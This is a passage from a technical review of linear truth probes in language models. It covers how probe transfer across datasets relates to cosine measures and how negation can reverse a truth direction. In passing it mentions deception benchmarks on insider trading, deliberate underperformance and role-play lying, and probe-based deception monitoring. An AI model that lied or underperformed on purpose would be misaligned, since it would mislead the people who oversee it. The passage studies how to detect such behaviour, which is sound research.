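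Ying and colleagues first observed the relationship in their study of truthfulness, before there was an explanation for it. For each pair of datasets, they plotted a frozen truth probe's AUROC on the target dataset against its Mahalanobis cosine with the probe trained on that dataset. A straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. They also simulated five kinds of data in 500 to 1,000 dimensions, some with heavy tails and skew. In all five, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.012 and 0.553 for the plain cosine.

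The later paper, which contains the theorem, extends the test to eight conditions with three models and 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on gender classification and eight general language benchmarks. Ying and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes throughout. They split each target dataset in half, used one half to compute the covariance and train the target's own probe, and measured the frozen probe's AUROC on the other half.

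| Model and layer | Datasets | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², plain cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | Truth | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layers 20, 50 and 65 | Truth | 0.990, 0.963 and 0.976 | between 0.42 and 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | Gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | General language | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
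| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 19 | Truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The Mahalanobis cosine needs the full covariance matrix. When Ying and colleagues kept only the variance of each coordinate and dropped the correlations, R² fell to 0.438 in the main condition and 0.002 on the general language benchmarks, about as low as for the plain cosine. Keeping only the variances is equivalent to dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation and then taking the plain cosine, so the common practice of standardising activations before measuring an angle does not solve the problem. Standardising removes the effect of a few coordinates with very large values, but the directions in which language-model activations hardly vary generally run across many coordinates. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a different estimator of the full matrix, gave almost the same R² as the ordinary sample covariance.

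In the main condition, the plain cosine had an R² of 0.56 in the first paper and 0.44 in the second, although both used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B and truthfulness datasets. The difference most likely comes from the amount of training data. The first study used five-fold cross-validation, so it trained each probe on about 80 per cent of a dataset, while the second trained the target's own probe on half. With fewer examples, more of a probe's direction is sampling noise, and most of that noise falls in low-variance dimensions, where it lowers the plain cosine without affecting the scores. Any difference in regularisation would affect the same dimensions (the first study chose a weight of 10⁻⁴ after trying six values). The Mahalanobis cosine had an R² of 0.98 in both papers, as we would expect if the two sets of probes differed mainly in dimensions where the data hardly vary.

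### When the line bends or splits

Ying and colleagues describe four conditions under which the straight line fails.

Using the within-class covariance Σ in place of C lowers R² from 0.98 to 0.83 on the main data. The cosine is then exactly s/z_max, the share of the best possible SNR that the frozen probe keeps. This ratio has no S-shape to cancel the bend in AUROC. If z_max is 285, the average estimate in the main condition, a probe with an SNR of 4 has a within-class cosine of 0.014, despite its nearly perfect AUROC. Tsatsos measures the share of class separation kept, which is the same kind of ratio but with the SNR of the successor's own probe in place of z_max.

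The reference probe also has to be close to the LDA direction. With a difference-of-means probe as the reference, R² is 0.79. The proof uses Σv = δ to turn uᵀΣv into u·δ. If v is δ, that term becomes uᵀΣδ, which s does not determine. Logistic regression is close enough to LDA, because the cosines computed with the two references had a correlation above 0.99 in every condition. This requirement matters particularly for truth probes, because Marks and Tegmark and many later researchers use the difference of means.

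If z_max is small, each task has its own line. The slope at the centre is 0.25 for a z_max of 1, 0.40 for 2 and 0.47 for 3. In synthetic data with z_max between 0.1 and 2, a separate line fit each task closely, but a single line through all of them had an R² of 0.67. A Mahalanobis cosine of 1 means only that the frozen probe is as good as the best direction, which has an AUROC of just 0.76 when z_max is 1.

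Unequal class sizes make the line steeper. If a share π of the examples is positive, the factor ¼ in C becomes π(1 − π). Synthetic data with π from 0.5 down to 0.004 gave an R² of 0.84. For a probe with an SNR of 2 and a large z_max, the cosine is 0.71 when the classes are balanced and 0.20 when 1 per cent of the examples are positive, although AUROC is 0.92 in both cases. Deception monitoring is one task with few positives. Finding v already requires labels, so the simplest remedy is to weight the two classes equally when computing C.

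Whether the scores are Gaussian seems to matter less than these four conditions. On the real data, 73 per cent of the score distributions had a skewness within ±0.5, and the simulated relationship stayed nearly linear even for distributions that Ying and colleagues designed to be non-Gaussian.

### Explaining transfer or forecasting it

Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires the target's own probe, which must be trained on labelled target examples. A researcher who has those examples can more easily run the frozen probe on them and measure its AUROC, which requires no assumptions about Gaussian scores or balanced classes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels as a limitation and suggest that future work could obtain the reference direction without them, for instance with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement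 and its negation.

The fit is also partly circular. When z_max is large, the target's own probe separates the classes so widely that its score is practically a copy of the label. Correlating the frozen probe's scores with that score is then the same as correlating them with the labels. The formula s/√(4 + s²) is the textbook expression for the point-biserial correlation, which is the correlation between a numerical score and a two-valued label, when the two classes are balanced. Meta-analysts use it to convert a standardised difference between two groups into a correlation. According to *Can we include dichotomous variables in meta-analytic structural equation modeling?*, earlier research on randomised trials found that the versions of this conversion that assume equal groups gave the most accurate estimates. The version in *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's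 d* has the same p(1 − p) factor that appears above for unequal classes.

For smaller values of z_max, the closed form divides one such correlation, between the frozen probe's scores and the label, by another, between the best probe's scores and the label. The R² of 0.98 therefore relates two measures of how well the frozen probe's scores match the labels. A tight relationship was inevitable once the scores were roughly Gaussian and the reference was close to LDA. The theorem explains why nearly perpendicular probes can transfer, but one cannot use it to predict transfer to unlabelled data.

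For the same reason, a high Mahalanobis cosine is weak evidence that two probes use the same feature. C includes the separation between the classes, so any two probes that separate the target's classes well will have correlated scores, even if they use different features. For example, a frozen probe with an SNR of 4 on a target where z_max is 20 keeps only a fifth of the available SNR, but its Mahalanobis cosine is 0.90. The within-class version is worse at predicting AUROC but better at telling such cases apart. It is 0.20 here, 0.37 in the example where both coordinates carry the label, and 1.00 in the example with the nearly constant coordinate, which is the only one of the three where the differences between the probes don't affect the scores.

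### Fewer examples than dimensions

The within-class version depends on a good estimate of z_max, and the published estimates, which range from 22 to 2,725, are poor. Even with an SNR of 20, below the lowest estimate, a probe would misrank only about one pair in 10⁴⁵ on new examples. For the probes on their own datasets, Ying and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.95, and 0.95 corresponds to an SNR of only 2.3.

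The estimates are so high because the samples have fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. The largest individual datasets have about 4,000 examples, and the smallest, on deception in role-play, has 371. Ying and colleagues estimated z_max on half of each. The activations have 8,192 dimensions in the largest model and more than 3,500 in the smallest. With fewer examples than dimensions, we can generally find a weight vector that gives every positive training example exactly the same score and every negative one the same lower score. The within-class variance along that vector is zero in the sample, so the estimated SNR is infinite.

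Only regularisation keeps the estimate finite. For their LDA directions, Ying and colleagues added 10⁻⁶ to every diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it. If they did the same for z_max, any component of δ along which the sample has no within-class variance contributes 1,000 times its length. A component of length 0.1 is then enough to give a z_max of 100, and the estimate depends more on the added constant than on the model.

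An inflated z_max may not harm the fit between AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine, and may even improve it. Ying and colleagues computed both C and the target's own probe from the same half of the target data. A probe that overfits this half nearly reproduces its labels, so the Mahalanobis cosine is close to the correlation between the frozen probe's scores and those labels, as the large-z_max formula requires. The R² then partly reflects how well the frozen probe's performance on one half of a dataset predicts its performance on the other half. Testing whether the true z_max is above 20 would require either many more examples than dimensions or projecting the activations onto a few hundred directions chosen without the labels.

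### Predicting accuracy without labels

Related research tries to forecast accuracy on unlabelled data. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) uses nearly the same quantity, the cosine weighted by the within-class covariance, as a "similarity score" between two linear classifiers. This score and the classifiers' accuracies together determine how often the two make the same prediction, which can be measured without labels.

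In many image and text benchmarks, models' accuracies on new data fall on a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the original data, with the scale stretched near 0 and 1. The rate at which pairs of models agree often falls on the same line. A researcher can then fit the line to agreement, which requires no labels, and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data. Baek and colleagues analyse when this works for linear classifiers. Even if the new data differ only in the size of the class separation or of the noise, the two lines match only for certain combinations of accuracy and similarity, and this range narrows as the shift grows. When the variance is concentrated in a few directions, the similarity scores vary widely and many pairs fall outside the range. Language-model activations have such concentrated variance, so the method may well be unreliable for probes.

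### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had already argued against the plain cosine on other grounds. At its last layer, a language model has a vector λ(x) for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary, and it gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every text vector by the inverse transpose of A, the dot products and probabilities stay the same, but the angles between concept directions change. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine which angles are correct.

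Park and colleagues choose an inner product by requiring that concepts which can vary independently be perpendicular. A word can change from English to French without changing from male to female, so those two directions should be perpendicular, while English-to-French and English-to-Russian need not be. They also assume that two such concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. These requirements narrow the choice to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. Having no principle for setting these numbers, they set them all to 1, which gives

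⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

This formula inverts its covariance matrix, while the Mahalanobis cosine does not, because the two covariances describe different vectors. Park and colleagues prove that a concept's direction among the word vectors acts as a probe on the text vectors. Cov(γ) therefore describes vectors that take the probe's place in the dot product, while C describes the activations that a probe scores. Applying A changes neither measure. The two measures would agree at the last layer if C were proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹, but there is no particular reason to expect this.

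The evidence for this inner product is mixed. In LLaMA-2-7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under it, and related concepts, such as those about verbs, formed visible blocks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. This is a serious problem because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

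Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested this more directly by mapping concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs, weighting the space by the word vectors' covariance. As a control, they kept the amounts of variance but assigned them to random directions. The real covariance beat an unweighted mapping in 50.3 per cent of cases and the randomised one in 51.0 per cent, so the particular directions in Cov(γ) made no measurable difference. By contrast, the directions matter for the Mahalanobis cosine, since R² falls sharply without the correlations between coordinates.

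Researchers still use Park and colleagues' inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how separable languages are. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an alternative defined on the activations, which, unlike the word vectors, change with the input. For the same reason, Park and colleagues' measure is of limited use for studying transfer. It uses one matrix for the whole model, so the cosine between two probes is the same on every dataset, while the SNR depends on each dataset's δ and Σ. Park and colleagues also leave the intermediate layers, where most truth and sentiment probes operate, to future work.

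## Truth probes that transfer between datasets with nearly orthogonal weights

Researchers tested truth probes on new datasets before they compared the probes' angles, and even the early results were mixed. Some probes worked on topics unrelated to their training data, while others did little better than chance.

### Early transfer experiments

Marks and Tegmark ran their transfer experiments on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most of their datasets use fixed templates for statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words or the relative size of two numbers, and three contain more varied statements from earlier research. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish translations. This held for probes trained with logistic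 regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search. Probes on the 7-billion-parameter model transferred less well.

The test was slightly more lenient than frozen transfer because Marks and Tegmark centred each dataset on its own mean and used probes without an offset. The accuracies therefore reflect each probe's direction more than its threshold.

They also checked whether a probe for plausible text would do as well as a probe for truth. They trained one on passages that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. It was accurate on the Spanish translations, where a statement's truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability the model assigns to it. It did worse than chance on some datasets where that correlation is negative. Accuracy on the Spanish translations is therefore weak evidence on its own that a probe tracks truth rather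 than plausibility. The truth probes also beat the plausibility probe on average across all the test datasets, which is better evidence.

In 2024 another researcher posted a larger comparison to an online forum. It covered about 1,500 probes, trained with eight methods on 18 datasets from three earlier papers and at ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat. The researcher tested each probe on every dataset and reported its recovered accuracy, which is its accuracy on a new dataset divided by the best accuracy any training method achieved there. Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36 per cent had a recovered accuracy above 80 per cent. The best, a difference-of-means probe trained on questions about the topics of encyclopedia entries, averaged 92.8 per cent.

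Recovered accuracy is not corrected for chance. On a two-answer dataset, guessing recovers 53 per cent if the best probe scores 95 per cent, but 80 per cent if the best probe scores only 62.5 per cent. This makes the 36 per cent figure hard to interpret. The clustering of the datasets is more informative, because the three clusters matched the papers the datasets came from. Each paper has its own style of prompt, so some of the transfer may depend on similar wording.

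Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, asked whether more varied training data would help. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, each with correct and incorrect answers, and kept eight for testing, from three kinds of task (closed-book questions, summarisation and sentence completion). They probed the output of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part, which gave accuracies at least 3 points higher than probing the residual stream. The table shows average accuracy on the eight test datasets for LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

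| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets of the tested kind | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All of these, plus the tested dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A logistic-regression probe trained on it alone scored 82 per cent on held-out TruthfulQA questions and 28 points lower on the other datasets. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than AUROC, so some of that loss may come from a shifted threshold. Training on 41 datasets recovered about half of the loss, and ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. On Mistral-7B, the difference-of-means probe trained on other kinds of task reached 77 per cent accuracy.

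The bottom row probably overstates what the broader probes missed. Just over half of logistic regression's gain between the second row and the last comes from the two summarisation datasets. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4-turbo to write false answers for many of the datasets that had only correct answers, so a probe trained on the tested dataset could partly be learning to distinguish GPT-4-turbo's writing from the original text.

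### The argument for separate truth directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA on general knowledge, SQuAD on reading comprehension, BioASQ on biology, SVAMP on simple arithmetic and GSM8K on harder word problems. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. They trained logistic-regression probes to predict these judgments from the last layer's activation at the stop token that ends the answer. Results were similar with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, and with activations from a layer three quarters of the way up the model.

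Their argument has five premises:

1. A probe trained on one task usually ranks another task's answers worse than that task's own probe does.
2. The weight vectors of most pairs of probes are nearly orthogonal.
3. Pairs with a higher cosine similarity transfer better, so the angles explain the failures.
4. Probes that may use only a few coordinates choose almost entirely different ones for different tasks.
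5. Neither training on several tasks nor using a more flexible probe solves the problem.

They conclude that language models probably have several "geometries of truth", which are specific to tasks and cannot be reconciled.

The transfer results look more like groups of tasks than seven separate tasks. Probes for the three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another, while biology and mathematics were separate from that group.

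Azizian and colleagues define "nearly orthogonal" generously, as any cosine below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and is about 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions, which is about 0.017. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7.

Across the 42 ordered pairs of tasks, the cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with the difference between the frozen probe's AUROC and that of the target's own probe, so it explained 35 per cent of the variation in that difference. The reported p-value, about 4 in 100,000, is valid only if the pairs are independent, but they reuse the same seven probes and each cosine appears twice. Azizian and colleagues call the angle the cause of the lost performance, which a correlation cannot establish. Similar tasks are likely to have similar class-mean differences, covariances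 and formats, any of which could both improve transfer and raise the cosine.

The sparse probes were trained with a penalty on absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero, instead of the usual penalty on squared weights. This did not reduce accuracy. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15 per cent of the coordinates in use, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30 per cent. But when several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can determine which one. In the earlier example with two coordinates that both carry the label, one sparse probe could use only the first and another only the second. They would share no coordinates and have a cosine of exactly 0, yet both would have an AUROC of at least 0.998. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two sparse probes trained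 on separate halves of one task.

The attempts to combine tasks provide the strongest evidence for the conclusion. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, where it did substantially worse than the seventh task's own probe. A mixture of 16 small neural networks did no better. They also used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the other six tasks' probes, but this also did worse than the seventh task's own probe. Noise in directions where the data hardly vary cannot explain that result, because it would not affect AUROC. The six probes therefore missed some of the information about correctness in the seventh task.

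Azizian and colleagues also mistakenly infer orthogonality from the finding that a probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate weight vectors. They argue that overlapping directions would interfere destructively when added, but only opposing directions do. Adding two vectors that point the same way gives a longer vector in that direction, which ranks examples exactly as before. Both the sum and the jointly trained probe came close to the task-specific probes on all seven tasks, which is hard to explain if the tasks have irreconcilable geometries.

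The practical problem they describe is still real. They wanted a probe to accept fewer than 30 per cent of the wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default threshold, it accepted 34 per cent on average, and 69 per cent or more in the worst fifth of cases. A cautious method for setting the threshold reduced the average to 9 per cent, but the probe then accepted only 24 per cent of the correct answers, down from 52.

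### Near-zero cosines with good and bad transfer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues reply that the plain cosine is the wrong measure. Besides the definitional and empirical statements described earlier, their data include three more types of truth:

- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model's response says that a described action is or is not wrong

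Each type has about 1,200 statements, except the ethical type, which has 4,000. The probes were also tested on two kinds of lying and on three existing deception benchmarks, which cover insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in a role.

In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of the five types of truth worked well on the other types and on some of the deception benchmarks, but sycophantic lying was a clear exception. The plain cosine similarity between probe weights was close to zero for most pairs, both those that transferred almost perfectly, such as definitional to empirical statements, and those that transferred badly, such as sycophantic lying to definitional statements.

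Although the plain cosines were near zero, pairs with slightly higher values tended to transfer better, with a squared rank correlation of 0.75 between cosine and AUROC. Ying and colleagues attribute Azizian and colleagues' modest correlation to the same weakness of the measure. On Ying and colleagues' own data, the Mahalanobis cosine tracked transfer much more closely. A better similarity measure can explain why probes failed on Azizian and colleagues' tasks, but it does not improve their AUROC.

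Between the two studies, the set of probes with lower cosines transferred better, which is the opposite of what their angles alone would suggest. Ying and colleagues' probes mostly transferred well with cosines near zero, while Azizian and colleagues' probes often transferred badly despite cosines of up to 0.7.

The good transfer among Ying and colleagues' datasets may have little to do with truth. For four of the five types, Gemini-3-Pro wrote both the true claims and their false versions, and every claim appears as the reply to the same request, "Please tell me a fact." Some false versions add "not" to a true claim, so a probe that responded partly to negation would transfer between these four datasets. Other false versions change a number or substitute a wrong name, which limits this shortcut. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may contain misleading cues. Transfer to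 and from the ethical statements is better evidence that the probes detect truth, because "This is not wrong" is true of some actions and false of others.

Difference-of-means probes show the same combination of low cosines and uneven transfer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gave five small models multiple-choice questions with each possible answer filled in. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences over 50 questions for each dataset. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value.

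In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction was nearly orthogonal to the biology and TruthfulQA directions. On biology, it chose the right answer 20.4 percentage points more often than a baseline that picks the model's most probable answer, while the biology direction gave no improvement. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction improved on the baseline by only 4.8 points, against 41.5 for TruthfulQA's own direction. Armstrong and colleagues have since given the paper a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the gains over the baseline warrant caution. The comparison between the frozen ARC direction and each target dataset's own direction does not depend on that baseline.

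With only 50 questions, however, sampling noise alone would produce low cosines. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference is 11.2 times as long as σ, the typical standard deviation of one coordinate across questions. Its squared length is therefore about 125σ². Averaging over 50 questions leaves an error of about σ/√50 in each of 4,096 coordinates, and the squared length of that error is

4,096 × σ²/50 ≈ 82σ²

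This leaves about 43σ² for the true direction. Two estimates of the same direction from separate sets of 50 questions would agree only in that part, so their cosine would be about 0.35 (43/125). Armstrong and colleagues' cosines for this model should be compared with 0.35 rather than 1, and they are still lower, at most 0.10. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same calculation gives about 0.6. The biology directions are even noisier because MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 practice questions per subject, which may also be why the ARC direction did better than the biology direction on biology.

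*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares the class-mean differences between hallucinated and correct answers, both across datasets and within them. Across datasets, these directions had cosines of at most 0.154, where random directions would give about 0.013. Within a single dataset, they were largely the same, so noise cannot be the main reason for the low cosines across datasets. The paper considers whether the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination, or differ in prompts, formatting and labelling. High agreement within a dataset fits both explanations, because its examples usually share a format as well as a kind of error.

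### From plain statements to logic and question answering

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as animals, chemical elements and inventors, and tested them on progressively less similar text. They used difference of means, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which looks for the boundary with the widest margin) and a small neural network. They also trained the same probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. AUROC was 1.0 on the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random copy, so the probes depended on something the model had learned.

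Transfer from affirmative statements to their negations varied greatly between models. Bao and colleagues counted a topic as a success if its AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

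From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the four types of probe gave nearly the same results, so the choice of model mattered more than the type of probe. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding that transfer improves with model size. But the table counts an AUROC just above 0.5 as a success, which is barely better than chance, so a success does not mean that the probe would be useful.

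On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", and did better on "and" for three of the topics. They also worked on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where they generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself. Showing the model five solved examples first usually raised AUROC, and the results were almost the same when three of the solutions were wrong.

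Bao and colleagues' test on TriviaQA is the closest to Azizian and colleagues' setting, because Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers. They sampled 20 answers per question, of which 55.3 per cent were correct. The probe trained on statements accepted 80.3 per cent of the answers, and 64.1 per cent of those were correct, so it accepted about 93 per cent of the correct answers and about 65 per cent of the wrong ones. It was a weak filter, but some of what it learned from plain statements did carry over to the model's own answers.

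### Why the results differ

The studies use the words "truth" and "correctness" for several different labels, as the table shows.

| Study | Who wrote the text | What the label records | Where the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Researchers, mostly from templates | Whether a statement is true | Middle layers, final punctuation |
| Liu and colleagues | Existing datasets, with some false answers from GPT models | Whether a supplied answer is correct | Selected attention heads, last token |
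| Azizian and colleagues | The model under study | Whether its own answer is correct | Last layer, stop token |
| Ying and colleagues | Mostly Gemini-3-Pro | Whether a statement is true | Layer 33 of 80, average over the response |
| Bao and colleagues | Researchers, and the model for TriviaQA | Whether a statement is true or an answer correct | Layer with the best class separation, last token |

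Much of the conflict between Azizian and colleagues and the more optimistic studies comes from this difference in labels. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to factual statements and explicitly exclude correct question answering. They also chose statements whose truth or falsity the models had very likely learned. When a model answers a question wrongly, it often lacks the relevant fact, so its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as false. A probe for correctness then has to rely on signs of uncertainty or difficulty. Those signs could easily differ between an unfamiliar name in a trivia question and a slip in a word problem, even if the model represented the truth of familiar statements the same way across datasets.

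Format varies along with this difference. Azizian and colleagues' tasks differ in question length, the presence of a passage and the form of the answer, whereas four of Ying and colleagues' five types share a prompt. Armstrong and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they used their ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to TriviaQA questions. The direction selected a correct answer 35.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the model's default answer was correct (36.0 per cent). Perfect selection would have reached 46.7 per cent. They attribute the result to the longer, less regular answers, but the switch from supplied answers to the model's own could equally explain it. Separating the two explanations would require supplied and self-written answers in the same format.

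The type of probe has a modest effect on transfer. In Liu and colleagues' tests on unseen kinds of task, difference of means beat logistic regression by 1 point on LLaMA-2-7B-chat and 5 points on Mistral-7B, compared with the 28 points lost by training on TruthfulQA alone. The type of probe and the strength of the penalty probably affect the cosine more than they affect transfer, because a weak penalty leaves more noise in directions that hardly affect the scores. Ying and colleagues found that probes for sycophancy and for other types of truth point in less similar directions in chat models than in base models, but with the Qwen models the difference appeared only when they made the penalty 10,000 times stronger.

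Ying and colleagues also selected the layer, type of probe, token averaging and penalty that gave the best average transfer among their types of truth. Azizian and colleagues chose only the penalty, based on accuracy on the training task, so Ying and colleagues' probes had an advantage of unknown size. Applying Ying and colleagues' selection procedure to the seven question-answering tasks, without using the final test tasks for selection, would show how much of the gap remains.

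Labels and probe settings do not explain every failure. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on tasks that require increasing numbers of steps. Probes transferred well between tasks that only required the model to recall facts, but much less well to most of those that required it to count them. A probe trained on a simple counting task had an AUROC of 0.57 on a harder one, while a probe trained on the harder task itself reached 0.82, so the information was linearly available but the simpler task's probe did not capture it. Probes for arithmetic also deteriorated quickly once an expression contained more than one operation.

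Azizian and colleagues found a similar boundary between general knowledge and mathematics in a different setting. Both results suggest that a probe trained on recalled facts does not reliably detect whether a calculation is correct. Another direction might still work for both, since training a probe on one task does not favor directions that also work elsewhere. Ying and colleagues found directions that worked across their own datasets by training on all of them together, including the sycophantic lies on which the single-type probes had failed.

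## Truth probes that fail or reverse on new statements

A frozen truth probe can fail on new statements in three ways. It may no longer separate true statements from false ones, it may separate them with the labels swapped, or it may rank them correctly but have its threshold in the wrong place. These failures need different remedies, but they often can't be distinguished by accuracy alone.

### Chance, reversal and a misplaced threshold

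A fall to chance means an SNR near zero, a reversal means a negative SNR, and a misplaced threshold leaves the SNR unchanged.

| Outcome | AUROC | Accuracy on a balanced target | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to chance | About 0.5 | About 50% | A different direction |
| Reversal | Well below 0.5 | Usually below 50% | Reverse the sign of the scores |
| Misplaced threshold | Unchanged | Between 50% and its former level | A new threshold |

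When the classes are balanced and equally spread, a misplaced threshold alone cannot push accuracy below 50 per cent. At worst, every score falls on the same side of the threshold and the probe gives every statement the same label. Accuracy of 20 per cent is therefore good evidence of a reversal, but accuracy of 50 per cent could come from any of the three failures. Reversing the sign is trivial, but finding out that it is wrong requires labelled target examples.

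A score for the whole dataset can also hide a reversal. Suppose half the target statements contain "not", and a probe gives +1 to true affirmative and false negated statements and −1 to the rest. Its AUROC is 1 on the affirmative half and 0 on the negated half, but 0.5 on the whole set, the same as random guessing.

### A truth direction that flips under negation

Negation is the best-understood cause of reversal. Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that classifiers trained on affirmative statements can fail on the same statements with "not" inserted. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They took six sets of affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", added a negated version of each set, and recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They then approximated each activation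 as

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the mean of the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

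The class-mean difference is therefore 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. This is the same interaction as in the example with red and blue shapes, with negation in place of colour. If t_P is perpendicular to t_G and a times as long, the two class-mean differences are proportional to (1, a) and (1, −a), and their cosine is

(1 − a²) / (1 + a²)

The table shows what happens when the class means are 3 apart along t_G and the within-class standard deviation is 1 in every direction.

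| a | Cosine | Affirmative probe on affirmative statements (AUROC) | Affirmative probe on negated statements (AUROC) | Probe along t_G on either (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.991 | 0.923 | 0.983 |

The probe's performance on the kind of statement it was trained on does not predict the reversal. That performance is highest when a is 2, because t_P helps separate true affirmative statements from false ones. A probe along t_G does slightly worse on affirmative statements but works equally well on both kinds of statement.

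Yang and colleagues point out that a negative cosine between the class-mean differences means that a transferred difference-of-means probe points the wrong way. LDA and logistic regression can behave differently. If a is 2 but the within-class variance along t_P is 9 instead of 1, LDA reduces the weight on that coordinate and gives the direction (1, 2/9). This probe has an AUROC of 0.84 on negated statements, although the cosine between the class-mean differences is still −0.6. The same activations could therefore show a reversal with a difference-of-means probe and a successful transfer with LDA.

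### Evidence for the two directions

Bürger and colleagues estimated t_G and t_P from five topics and tested them on the sixth. Classifying by t_G was accurate for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P was accurate for affirmative statements but almost always wrong for negated ones. A misplaced threshold cannot explain these errors, because they centred each dataset on its own mean. When they trained an ordinary classifier on affirmative statements alone, its direction hardly separated true negated statements from false ones, as in the row of the table where a is 1.

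To see whether two directions are enough, Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true statements and for false statements separately in each dataset, then looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. For affirmative and negated statements together, the top two directions accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance. One had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with t_G, and the other had 0.93 with t_P. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third large direction.

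However, a probe can also use information outside t_G and t_P. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, probably by using features specific to that topic. A direction trained on the remaining activations for affirmative and negated statements did not generalise, but adding "and" statements to the training data restored transfer to statements with "and" and "or". This suggests there may also be smaller shared directions.

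True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but not along t_P. This may help explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on comparisons did so well on Spanish translations, since putting weight on t_P would do little to help a probe classify comparisons.

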